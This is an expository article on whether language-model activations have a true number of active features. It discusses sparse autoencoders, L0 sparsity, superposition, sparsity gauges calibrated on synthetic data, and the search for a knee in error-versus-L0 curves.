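# Do neural activations have a true number of active features?

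## What a true number of active features would be

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an *activation vector*. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads. The vector's entries, called neurons, often have no clear meaning of their own. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

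Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal state, therefore look for other units. Their usual candidate is the *feature*: a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector x is then roughly a weighted sum,

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … = Σ zᵢaᵢ,

where each aᵢ is a direction of length one and its *coefficient* zᵢ gives the strength of that feature on the token. Most coefficients are zero. For the token "Canada", Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, suggest that the sum might contain directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If that were the whole sum, four features would be active. Whether a real network has such a number, or whether the number comes from the method of counting, is unsettled.

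Some direct evidence supports the additive view. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. The same was true for photographs of a dog, a cat and the pair. Across ten further examples, the match was well above the baseline for activation vectors but not for raw pixels.

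### More features than dimensions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap slightly, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* explains that although a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Even random directions tend to be nearly at right angles when there are many dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that the expected overlap between two random directions in D dimensions shrinks like 1/√D, which is about 0.02 for D = 2,500.

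Superposition causes interference between features, and the amount depends on how many are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, measuring the activation vector along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the input exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no method of reading it can distinguish this case from one where no features are active.

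So superposition needs *sparsity*, meaning that few features are active at a time. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) assumes that each activation vector has at most s active features, with s far below the total number of features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) assumes only that a typical vector is *approximately* a sum of a few features. Counting the active features then requires someone to decide how much error to tolerate before adding another term.

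### Learning a dictionary

Nobody hands the researcher the directions aᵢ. They have to come from the activation vectors themselves, and the standard tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from few parts. It has two halves. The encoder takes in an activation vector and computes one number for each entry of the dictionary:

z = σ(W(x − b) + c).

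Here W is a matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions, weighted by those numbers, to get x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ. The set of directions is called the *dictionary*, and the number of directions is the *dictionary size* or width. Each entry is called a *latent*, a neutral word chosen because an entry might not match a feature of the network.

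Training adjusts all of this to make a loss small, typically

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty on z).

The left-hand term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the activation vector and its approximation. The right-hand term is the *sparsity penalty*, and λ sets its strength. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072.

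*L0* is the number of latents with a nonzero coefficient, usually averaged over tokens. Finding the exact optimum under an L0 penalty is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, so the early SAEs penalized the sum of the coefficients instead (the L1 penalty). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how the L1 penalty makes every active coefficient too small. If a vector lies 5 units along a direction and the penalty weight λ is 2, the loss (5 − z)² + 2z is smallest when the coefficient z is 4 instead of the correct value, 5.

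Later designs control the count more directly. A TopK SAE replaces the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies this rule across a batch of b tokens and keeps the b × k largest values, so k is only an average and a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. A penalty with strength λ still affects how many latents are active. In every design, the person training the SAE chooses a number, k or λ, that affects L0.

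### One vector, several counts

If a dictionary has two directions, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the activation vector (3, 4) is 3a + 4b, so two latents are active. If we add a third direction, c = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one, the same vector can be written as 5c. One latent is then enough, even though the network has not changed.

The penalty moves the count as well. Suppose that the loss is the squared error plus a charge of λ for each active direction. With only a and b available, using both costs 2λ, using b alone costs 9 + λ (the 3 units along a go missing, and 3² = 9), and using nothing costs 25. With c available, using it alone costs λ. The cheapest choice is then:

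| Charge per active direction | Active directions, dictionary {a, b} | Active directions, dictionary {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| λ below 9 | 2 | 1 |
| λ from 9 to 16 | 1 | 1 |
| λ from 16 to 25 | 0 | 1 |
| λ above 25 | 0 | 0 |

For λ between 9 and 16, both dictionaries give one active feature, but only by coincidence. One uses b and leaves an error of 9, while the other uses c and leaves no error.

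The example suggests three conditions for a well-defined number of active features. One is that the decomposition must be unique. The vector (4, 4) fails this condition with the three-direction dictionary, because it equals both 4a + 4b and a + 5c. Both decompositions use two directions and have zero error, so the count is still two, but it no longer corresponds to one particular set of active directions. Theorems guarantee uniqueness when few directions are active and the directions overlap little.

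A true count should also stay the same over a wide range of the penalty λ, or some value of k should stand out from its neighbours in a way that doesn't depend on the preferences of the person choosing it. Requiring the same count at every λ would be too strict, because a large enough penalty switches every feature off.

The count should also not change with dictionary size. The total number of features is a separate question, on which Shi and colleagues cite the release notes of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, for the point that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. A larger dictionary can split a latent without changing how many are active. In the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) at size 512 became three at size 4,096: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and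 one for strings that encode ordinary text. If only one of the three is active on any given token, L0 doesn't change. Adding a direction like c does lower L0, because one active latent replaces two. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) treats splitting as a challenge to the older conjecture that a large enough dictionary would find the network's true features.

Combined directions are a real concern. Klindt and colleagues treat "pink ball" as one term when they add it to "elephant". Elsewhere they subtract "ball" from "pink ball" to get a direction for "pink", which turns an elephant into a pink elephant. The same activation vector contains one feature or two, depending on which directions the dictionary includes.

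Synthetic data has a true number of active features, because the experimenter wrote the process that generated the vectors. The *true L0* is the average number of features active per vector in that process. If a program produced (3, 4) by adding 3a and 4b, the true count for that vector is two, and the shorter description 5c is wrong even though it gives exactly the same vector. We can't tell from a single vector which description is right, but we might be able to from many. If the amounts of a and b vary independently across the data, c is useful only for the few vectors that happen to lie along it. If the amounts always come in the ratio 3 to 4, there is little reason to call a and b separate features.

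### An average and a count for each token

L0 is usually reported as an average, so an L0 of 50 could mean 50 active latents on every token, or 10 on half the tokens and 90 on the rest. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs that allocate latents freely across tokens. The resulting counts have two peaks, and the lower one comes from the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This token is easy to reconstruct, but the SAE uses 10 latents on it when one would be enough in an ideal dictionary.

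A claim about the true number of active features can be about the average across tokens or about each token, and the per-token claim is much stronger. An SAE can have the right average and still give too many latents to easy tokens and too few to hard ones. TopK with a single k gives some tokens the wrong number of latents whenever the true counts differ between tokens, whatever k is.

### Where the question came from

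In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues set the sparsity of the features themselves. They generated artificial feature values, setting each one to zero with probability S and otherwise drawing it uniformly between 0 and 1. They then trained small networks to compress the values into fewer dimensions and recover them. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when all five were always active (S = 0). At S = 0.8 it represented four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at S = 0.9 it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

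Elhage and colleagues point out that their measure of sparsity, the probability S that a feature is zero, differs from the one used in compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Compressed sensing measures sparsity by the number of nonzero entries. With n features, the average number active is n(1 − S). For n = 400, as in one of their experiments, S = 0.99 would give an average of 4 active features. If the features were independent, the count would still vary from input to input, and about 2 percent of inputs would have no active features.

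Elhage and colleagues chose S by hand, so their results show what networks do at a given level of sparsity but not how sparse the features of real models are. They list whether anyone can estimate this as an open question. They also concede that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature. They lean towards a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but they call this slightly circular.

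### Two positions

Researchers often treat L0 as a free setting. Developers of a new SAE type usually train it at several sparsity levels, plot reconstruction error against L0 (the *tradeoff curve*), and consider a design better if its curve is lower. No point on the curve is the right one; users choose a low L0 for short descriptions or a higher L0 for accurate ones. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) gives an example from applied statistics, where SAE latents stand in for properties of texts that could bias an estimated effect. With 128 latents and k set to 8, 16, 32 or 64, smaller values of k generally gave estimates with less error and let the analyst keep more of the data, while larger values gave confidence intervals that more often contained the true effect. The paper recommends choosing k according to which measure matters.

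One can hold this position without denying that features exist. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they take the reappearance of similar features in separately trained networks as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model. They also suspect that the "correct number of features" for a dictionary matters less than it first seems, because a small dictionary can summarize a large one. They are discussing dictionary size, but someone who considers L0 a free setting can say much the same about L0.

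Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hold the opposing view, that L0 has a correct value and that SAEs trained with a different L0 learn the wrong directions. If an activation vector is a sum of particular features, as the linear picture assumes, the number of features in that sum is fixed before anyone trains a dictionary. Training then pushes an SAE with too few active latents to blend features that tend to occur together. A wrong L0 would therefore damage the latents themselves, so treating the dictionary as a coarser summary would not fix the problem.

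One can accept that argument's premise and still doubt its conclusion. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* supposes that real features exist and asks whether some strength of the L1 penalty would recover them. A weaker penalty may let the SAE learn a rare feature it had missed, but it may also make the latents less sparse and so harder to interpret. Any setting is therefore likely to be a compromise between learning latents with a single meaning and avoiding latents that stand for combinations of features, and there may be no setting that achieves both. If so, a network could have a true number of active features, and an SAE set to exactly that number could still fail to find them.

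## A sparsity gauge calibrated on synthetic data and applied to BERT and GPT-2

If networks have a true number of active features, we might hope to build a gauge for it and test the gauge on data where we already know the number. Deng, Tao and Benton made an early attempt in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. They compared four gauges on synthetic data and applied the best two to small language models.

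They didn't train sparse autoencoders. They used sparse coding, an older method that has a dictionary but no encoder, so an optimization procedure has to search for the coefficients of each activation vector. If the columns of X are n activation vectors, the columns of Φ are the dictionary directions and α holds the coefficients, the procedure tries to minimize

L = (1/n) · (‖X − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁),

where ‖α‖₁ is the sum of all the coefficients, none of which may be negative. This is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, averaged over the vectors.

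The procedure alternates between improving the directions by gradient descent and choosing coefficients for each activation vector. To choose the coefficients, it picks the direction with the largest dot product, sets its coefficient to that dot product minus λ/2, subtracts the result from the vector and repeats with the remainder. It stops when the next coefficient would be zero or negative. Deng, Tao and Benton found that λ worked best at about a tenth of the largest coefficient. At that setting, the procedure ignores any direction whose dot product with the remainder is below about a twentieth of the largest coefficient, so the penalty affects the count before any gauge is applied.

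### Four candidate gauges

Deng, Tao and Benton wanted a gauge that stays the same when all activation vectors grow by the same factor, changes only slightly when the vectors change slightly, and gives about k when k features are fully active.

The obvious candidate for a measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero coefficients, L0. It is easy to understand, but a small disturbance can turn many zeros into small nonzero values. A second candidate is the final value of the loss L, which changes smoothly but depends on the scale of the vectors.

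The third is the *average coefficient norm*, ‖α‖₁ / ‖α‖∞, which is the average sum of the coefficients divided by the average largest coefficient. If three features are each active with strength 5, the norm is 15/5 = 3.

The fourth is the *normalized loss*, L / (λ‖α‖∞). When the reconstruction is perfect, it equals the average coefficient norm. Otherwise it also includes a term for the error. If the largest coefficient is M and λ is M/10, a squared error of M²/10 adds one to the normalized loss, as much as another feature with coefficient M would.

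### Calibration

To calibrate the gauges, Deng, Tao and Benton generated vectors with 256 entries from 1,024 random directions. Each direction was active with probability a/1,024, so the true L0 was a, and each active direction had a coefficient drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They added a little noise and fitted a dictionary of 2,048 directions to 16,384 of these vectors. The nonzero count was too high, while the two normalized gauges stayed close to the true L0 until it reached about 20 and then flattened.

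An appendix sets the "correct value" at a/2, half the number of active features, because active coefficients average one half. With 40 active features, the coefficients add up to about 20 and the largest is close to 1, so a perfect decomposition gives an average coefficient norm of about 20. On this definition, the gauges flatten at roughly 40 active features. A perfect count of nonzero coefficients would be 40, twice the "correct value", so some of the reported overestimate may come from the choice of target.

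A likely reason for the flattening is that a sum of many independent contributions looks increasingly like Gaussian noise, whatever the contributions are. Deng, Tao and Benton make a similar point about data with far more features than dimensions. The point at which the gauges stopped following the correct value also moved when they changed the setup:

| Features in the data | Dictionary size | Gauges follow the correct value up to about |
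|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 16 |

Halving or doubling the noise left the limit at about 20. Deng, Tao and Benton conclude that the method tolerates a dictionary up to four times too large. That is fair for readings below 16, but the limit was highest when the dictionary size matched the number of features and lowest when the mismatch was greatest. Three settings are too few to establish a rule, and one of them also changes the number of features. Still, nobody knows how many features a real network has, so we can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

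### An effective number is not a count

Suppose an activation vector has one coefficient of 10 and ten coefficients of 1. Eleven directions are active, but the average coefficient norm is (10 + 10)/10 = 2. Both numbers are correct, because the first counts active directions and the second weights each direction by the size of its coefficient.

The second number is an *effective number*, which gives small contributions less weight. Ecologists use the same idea when they describe a forest with one dominant species and ten rare ones as less diverse than a forest with eleven equally common species, a parallel that *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (2026) draws. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) defines a whole family of effective numbers, with a setting q that controls how heavily they discount small coefficients. For the example, they are:

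| q | Formula | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of nonzero coefficients | 11 |
| 1 | exponential of the entropy of the coefficients' shares | 6.3 |
| 2 | (sum of coefficients)² / (sum of their squares) | 3.6 |
| ∞ | (sum of coefficients) / (largest coefficient) | 2 |

The last row is the average coefficient norm of a single vector. If all eleven coefficients were equal, every row would give 11.

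The argument for an effective number is that it is stable. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) points out that the entries of real signals are rarely exactly zero, so the nonzero count often equals the length of the vector. When a vector has k large entries and many tiny ones, the q = 2 version of the effective number is close to k. To get close to k, a count needs a threshold, which someone has to choose.

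The argument for the count is that the question is how many features are active. If eleven features went into the example vector, 2 is wrong, no matter how weak ten of them are.

"Sparsity level" could reasonably refer to either number. *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) describes how Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria. Only the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, met all six. One criterion is that duplicating every entry shouldn't change the measure. Duplication doubles a count of active features, so no such count could meet all six. It seems clearest to call the normalized gauges measures of concentration and to keep "number of active features" for the count.

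Converting between the effective number and the count of active features requires knowing how the coefficients are distributed. The count is about twice the effective number in the calibration data and 5.5 times in the example, so an effective number of 15 could mean 30 active features or more than 80. Low readings from these gauges therefore don't directly contradict later estimates near 200 for Gemma-2-2B, which are counts and concern a much larger model.

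### Readings on language models

Deng, Tao and Benton first applied the gauges to token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before any other processing. They used four small versions of BERT (a Google model trained to fill in missing words), three models trained on simple children's stories, and models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-2 families. With eight times as many dictionary entries as dimensions, the decompositions explained over 90 percent of the variance.

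Every model had a much lower normalized loss than Gaussian noise, and all the readings were in the range where the gauge had worked on synthetic data. The readings grew more slowly than the number of dimensions. Some of the directions were interpretable. For example, the three largest coefficients for GPT-2's token "season" belonged to directions for television and radio shows, seasons of the year and lengths of time.

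They then ran the four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and measured every layer. All layers were sparse according to the normalized loss. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers were sparser again. Deng, Tao and Benton suggest that the model detects more high-level features as it goes deeper and then keeps only those needed for its prediction.

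The trend across layers is weaker evidence than the result for embeddings. The researchers chose λ to explain at least 98 percent of the variance, but they lacked the computing power to adapt it to each layer, so they used one value per BERT model, from 0.0027 for the smallest to 0.01 for the largest. Doubling all the activation vectors leaves the normalized loss unchanged only if λ doubles too. If the vectors are longer in some layers than in others, the same λ is a weaker penalty there, which could produce part of the trend. The dictionaries for these layers also had sixteen times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, and at that ratio the calibration held only up to about 16 active features.

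Because the gauges flatten, they can't measure a level much above 20. This doesn't make the lower readings wrong. A process with 200 independent features and uniformly distributed coefficients should give a reading on the plateau, and the embeddings gave readings below it. But 200 features of very unequal strength could also give a low reading, and the calibration didn't cover that case.

### Choosing a control

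A low reading is informative only when compared with readings on data that has no sparse features. Deng, Tao and Benton tested their gauges on three such datasets: Gaussian noise, noise in which a few vectors are extremely long, and vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1 at random. Both normalized gauges clearly separated these datasets from sparse synthetic data. The nonzero count failed on the noise with extremely long vectors, and the final loss failed on the Gaussian noise.

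Gaussian noise spread equally in all directions is a weak control. Suppose the activation vectors are Gaussian but lie in a 12-dimensional subspace. Twelve orthogonal directions and their opposites can then reconstruct every vector with at most 12 active at a time. The average coefficient norm would be about 5, even though no sparse features produced the data. Real embeddings may have some of this structure. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) estimates that GPT-2's embeddings, which have 768 entries, vary locally in only about 10 to 15 dimensions. This is very different from noise that fills all 768 dimensions, though it doesn't mean that the embeddings lie in a flat subspace.

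Embeddings are also a small dataset. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them, and a dictionary with eight times as many directions as the embedding dimension has 6,144, or about one for every eight embeddings. In *jake mendel's shortform*, Mendel warns that having so few vectors makes sparse coding much easier than in other layers, and proposes random embeddings as a comparison. An untrained embedding table normally consists of random Gaussian vectors, so for this layer the Gaussian control is close to that comparison if it uses the same number of vectors.

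For later layers, an untrained network is a much stronger control than noise because it processes the same text through the same architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They set k to 32 in the main experiments, so they compared how well 32 latents per vector could describe each network's activations. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained networks'. Reconstruction was often far worse when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new noise every time the token appeared.

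Simple algebra explains some of this. If a layer's input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z holds a few nonzero coefficients, multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the coefficients or the number of active features. Random networks may also make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with synthetic data that had 5 active features on average. The synthetic data was much sparser than the noise at a given reconstruction quality, but the gap was much smaller after both passed through a small random network. The outputs seemed fairly sparse regardless of the input.

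The BERT study had no control of this kind, so we can't tell from its readings for later layers how much of the sparsity came from training. Sparsity that also appears in a random network could still be real, but it would reflect the text or the architecture more than what the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find that latents in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. In tests for Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, SAEs trained on trained models generally scored significantly higher than those trained on random ones.

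Another option is to randomize the dictionary instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for ordinary ones. Each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, so the dictionaries weren't entirely random, but SAEs can evidently reconstruct activations well with little freedom to find the right directions.

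Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test is more worrying for any gauge based on coefficients and reconstruction error. They generated vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 features, with an average of 20 active per vector, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and a target L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The TopK SAE recovered only 43 percent when some features were much rarer than others, which seems likely to be the case in real networks.

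## The search for a knee in the curve of error against active features

We can also look for the true number of active features in tradeoff curves. If the error stopped falling at a particular number of active latents, that number would be a natural candidate.

Each point on such a curve is usually a separate SAE with the same dictionary size. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), for example, the points differ only in λ.

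Training a separate SAE for each k matters because a curve drawn from one TopK SAE can turn near the k chosen for its training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also changed k after training. As k increased, the error fell until k was slightly above its training value, then rose substantially.

### The ideal case

Suppose every activation vector is the sum of exactly 20 orthogonal features, each with a coefficient of 1, plus a little noise. With the right dictionary, the squared error is about 20 with no active latents, 19 with one, and close to 0 with 20. A 21st latent can only fit noise. The curve falls in a straight line until 20 latents are active and is almost flat after that, and the knee is the corner at 20 latents.

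Such a knee would also make the count insensitive to the penalty. If the penalty is λ per active latent, the sum of error and penalty is lowest at 20 latents for any λ below 1 and above the tiny amount by which an extra latent reduces error by fitting noise.

Knees appear in favourable conditions. In *Natural Representation of Composite Data with Replicated Autoencoders*, Negri, Bergamini and colleagues (2019) trained autoencoders on synthetic vectors built from 160 known features, each either fully present or absent. They plotted test error against the strength of an L1 penalty rather than the number of active units. The error rose slowly up to a knee and quickly beyond it, and the autoencoder recovered the most features at the knee.

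### The OpenAI sweep

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the standard large sweep on language models. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a family of models that share GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. They took activation vectors from a layer three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models. Their largest dictionary had 16 million latents, but they lacked the computing power to train it to convergence.

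To see how k and dictionary size act together, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 with k set to 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and with dictionaries of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand latents. They scaled the error so that always guessing the average vector would score 1. With n for the dictionary size, their fitted law is

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k),

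where α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, this works out at about

0.51 · k^(−0.18) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085).

As k doubles from 32 to 512, the fitted error falls from 0.47 to 0.43, 0.39, 0.36 and 0.33. Each doubling removes about 9 percent of the error, and there is no value of k after which extra latents suddenly help less.

The last term of the law doesn't contain the dictionary size n, so it is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues call this error irreducible, and it falls from about 0.20 at k = 32 to 0.16 at k = 512. They hadn't expected it, because an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent pointing in every direction and reconstruct any vector perfectly with k = 1. They tentatively suggest that activation vectors contain components with different amounts of structure,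 possibly including pure noise. In a synthetic test with 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, error fell with dictionary size as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small. Whatever its cause, the irreducible term flattens the curve of error against dictionary size, so it isn't a knee in the curve of error against k.

With the infinite dictionary, the error would drop to zero at k = 1 and stay there, producing a perfect knee at 1 regardless of how many features the network has. A sharp knee would therefore be evidence of a true number only if it stayed in place as the dictionary grew.

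The smooth law is weaker evidence against a knee than it looks, because a sum of two power laws has no knee, whatever data it is fitted to, and Gao and colleagues weren't testing for one. Their successive values of k also differed by a factor of two, so a small or blurred bend would be easy to miss.

Gao and colleagues reported one bend. In GPT-2 small, the relation between k and error began to depart from the law at about k = 256 and departed clearly at 512. But GPT-2 small's activation vectors have only 768 entries, and reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number. The SAE can then learn the directions that explain the most variance, and they found that many latents were active on a large share of tokens at these values of k. The bend reflects the length of the vector and probably has little to do with the number of features.

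### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly refitted the same kind of law. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the law to cover cases where only the first part of an ordered dictionary is in use, and fitted it to TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. The constants differ from those for GPT-4, but the law is again a sum of two smooth terms, and it explains 97.8 percent of the variation in log error. For a full dictionary of 32,768 latents, a doubling of k again removes roughly a tenth of the fitted error.

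Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and fitted the law separately at each layer. As a check, they left out one L0 at a time and predicted the log error there by interpolating between the others. The median R² of these predictions was above 0.99. This is some evidence against a sharp knee, which would tend to make nearby predictions less accurate, but not against a gentle bend, which interpolation can follow well.

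Zaher and colleagues compared their law with one that includes a "soft knee" in dictionary size, not L0. The law with an irreducible term was the best of four candidates at five of the six layers where they could fit it. Those fits covered L0 from 16 to 192, so they couldn't reveal a knee near 200, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for the smaller model.

None of these sweeps reports a knee that would mark a number of active features, though none set out to find one.

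### A smooth curve still seems to have an elbow

A power law has no special point, even though these curves seem to bend on an ordinary plot, where they drop steeply at first and then level off. If error = k^(−0.5), doubling k always removes 29 percent of the error, whether k goes from 2 to 4 or from 2,000 to 4,000.

A common way to locate an elbow is to draw a straight line (a chord) between the two ends of the curve and choose the point farthest below it. At that point the curve runs parallel to the chord. For k^(−0.5) plotted from 1 to K, the slopes match when

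k = (√K · (√K + 1) / 2)^(2/3).

With K = 100, this is 55^(2/3), or about 14. The elbow moves out as the plot gets longer:

| Plot runs from 1 to | Elbow on ordinary axes | Elbow with k on a logarithmic axis | Slope of the chord on ordinary axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 7 | −0.0091 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 13 | −0.00097 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 22 | −0.000099 |

If both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line and has no elbow at all.

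The law for GPT-4 also gives an elbow that moves with the plotted range. At 32,768 latents, a plot that starts at k = 32 has its elbow near 105 if it stops at 256 and near 165 if it stops at 512. Depending on where the plot stops, a reader could find support for an expectation of about a hundred active features or of more.

Published detectors formalize this rule. The one by Morgado, Martino and San Millán-Castillo (2022), in *Universal and Automatic Elbow Detection for Learning the Effective Number of Components*, first shifts the error curve V so that its lowest value is zero. It then chooses the k that minimizes

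V(k) + (V(0) / k_max) · k.

This is an error plus a fixed penalty for each component, the same form as the penalized loss in the example of one vector with several counts. The penalty λ = V(0)/k_max is the curve's height at zero divided by the largest k plotted. In the table, λ is the absolute value of the chord's slope, so extending the plot from 100 to 10,000 makes the penalty per latent about 90 times smaller. The detector therefore still depends on a choice of penalty, which the plotted range determines.

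Morgado and colleagues see the dependence on k_max as reasonable, because we should keep more components if they reduce the error. They define k_max as the point where the error stops falling, so adding a flat stretch to the plot doesn't change the result. Stretching either axis by a constant factor also leaves the elbow at the same point on the curve. On 2,500 points drawn from five clusters, their detector found the correct number. But if the error follows a power law, it never stops falling, so k_max is wherever the researcher stopped adding components.

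Statisticians know the problem from *k-means*, a method that divides data into k clusters and leaves the choice of k to the user. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, ran several detectors on toy data, each with two limits on k. One of them, Kneedle, rescales the curve to run from 0 to 1 and measures its distance from the diagonal, which is the chord rule again. It gave these answers:

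| Data | Correct number of clusters | Kneedle, lower limit on k | Kneedle, higher limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three well-separated clusters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three overlapping clusters | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Many clusters | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| A single Gaussian cloud | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The limits were 10 and 25, except for the data with many clusters, where they were 50 and 100. Kneedle was reliable only when the clusters were so distinct that the knee was obvious. It also found several clusters in a cloud of points that had none. Schubert recommends comparing the error with the error that structureless data would give. For SAEs, one could similarly fit a smooth law on logarithmic axes and look for a departure that stays at the same L0 when the plotted range and the dictionary size change.

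### How a real knee could disappear

Someone who believes in a true L0 can reply that the ideal case was too simple. Even if every token has a definite number of active features, several things can hide the knee.

The coefficients may be very unequal. Suppose a vector has exactly 20 active features at right angles to each other, with coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/20. The first ten latents remove 97 percent of the squared error, and the twentieth removes only 0.16 percent. The error reaches zero at 20, but the curve is so flat by then that nobody would see a corner.

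Noise further blurs the corner. Once the SAE has used all the real features, it can still reduce the error with latents that happen to align with the noise, and a large dictionary is likely to contain some. Among 32,768 random directions, the best match typically has a dot product with the noise of about four times the noise's standard deviation along a single direction. A real feature with a smaller coefficient than that removes less error than the chance match. With 16 million latents, the threshold rises to about five standard deviations, so a larger dictionary can make weak features harder to distinguish from noise.

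The number of active features may also vary between tokens. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that these tokens have more active features. Suppose the true count is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 40 and all coefficients are 1. The true L0 is then 20.5 on average, but a TopK SAE with perfect directions still has 26 percent of its error left at k = 20, and its error curve bends smoothly to zero at k = 40. With BatchTopK, which lets the count vary between tokens, the error would fall in a straight line to zero at an average of 20.5. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs also let the count vary, so this explains their smooth curves less well.

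Finally, the dictionary may be imperfect. A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true feature's direction leaves 19 percent of that feature's squared length unexplained. With 20 features of strength 1, an error of about 3.8 would remain at k = 20, and further latents could reduce it. Below the true L0, a trained SAE can reach a lower error than the correct dictionary by blending features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on synthetic data. Together, these effects round off the knee by making the curve too low before it and too high after it.

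Some dictionaries may be imperfect because some features occupy several dimensions rather than a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this case in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In one regime of their model, the SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents. They have only preliminary evidence on whether real SAEs are in this regime.

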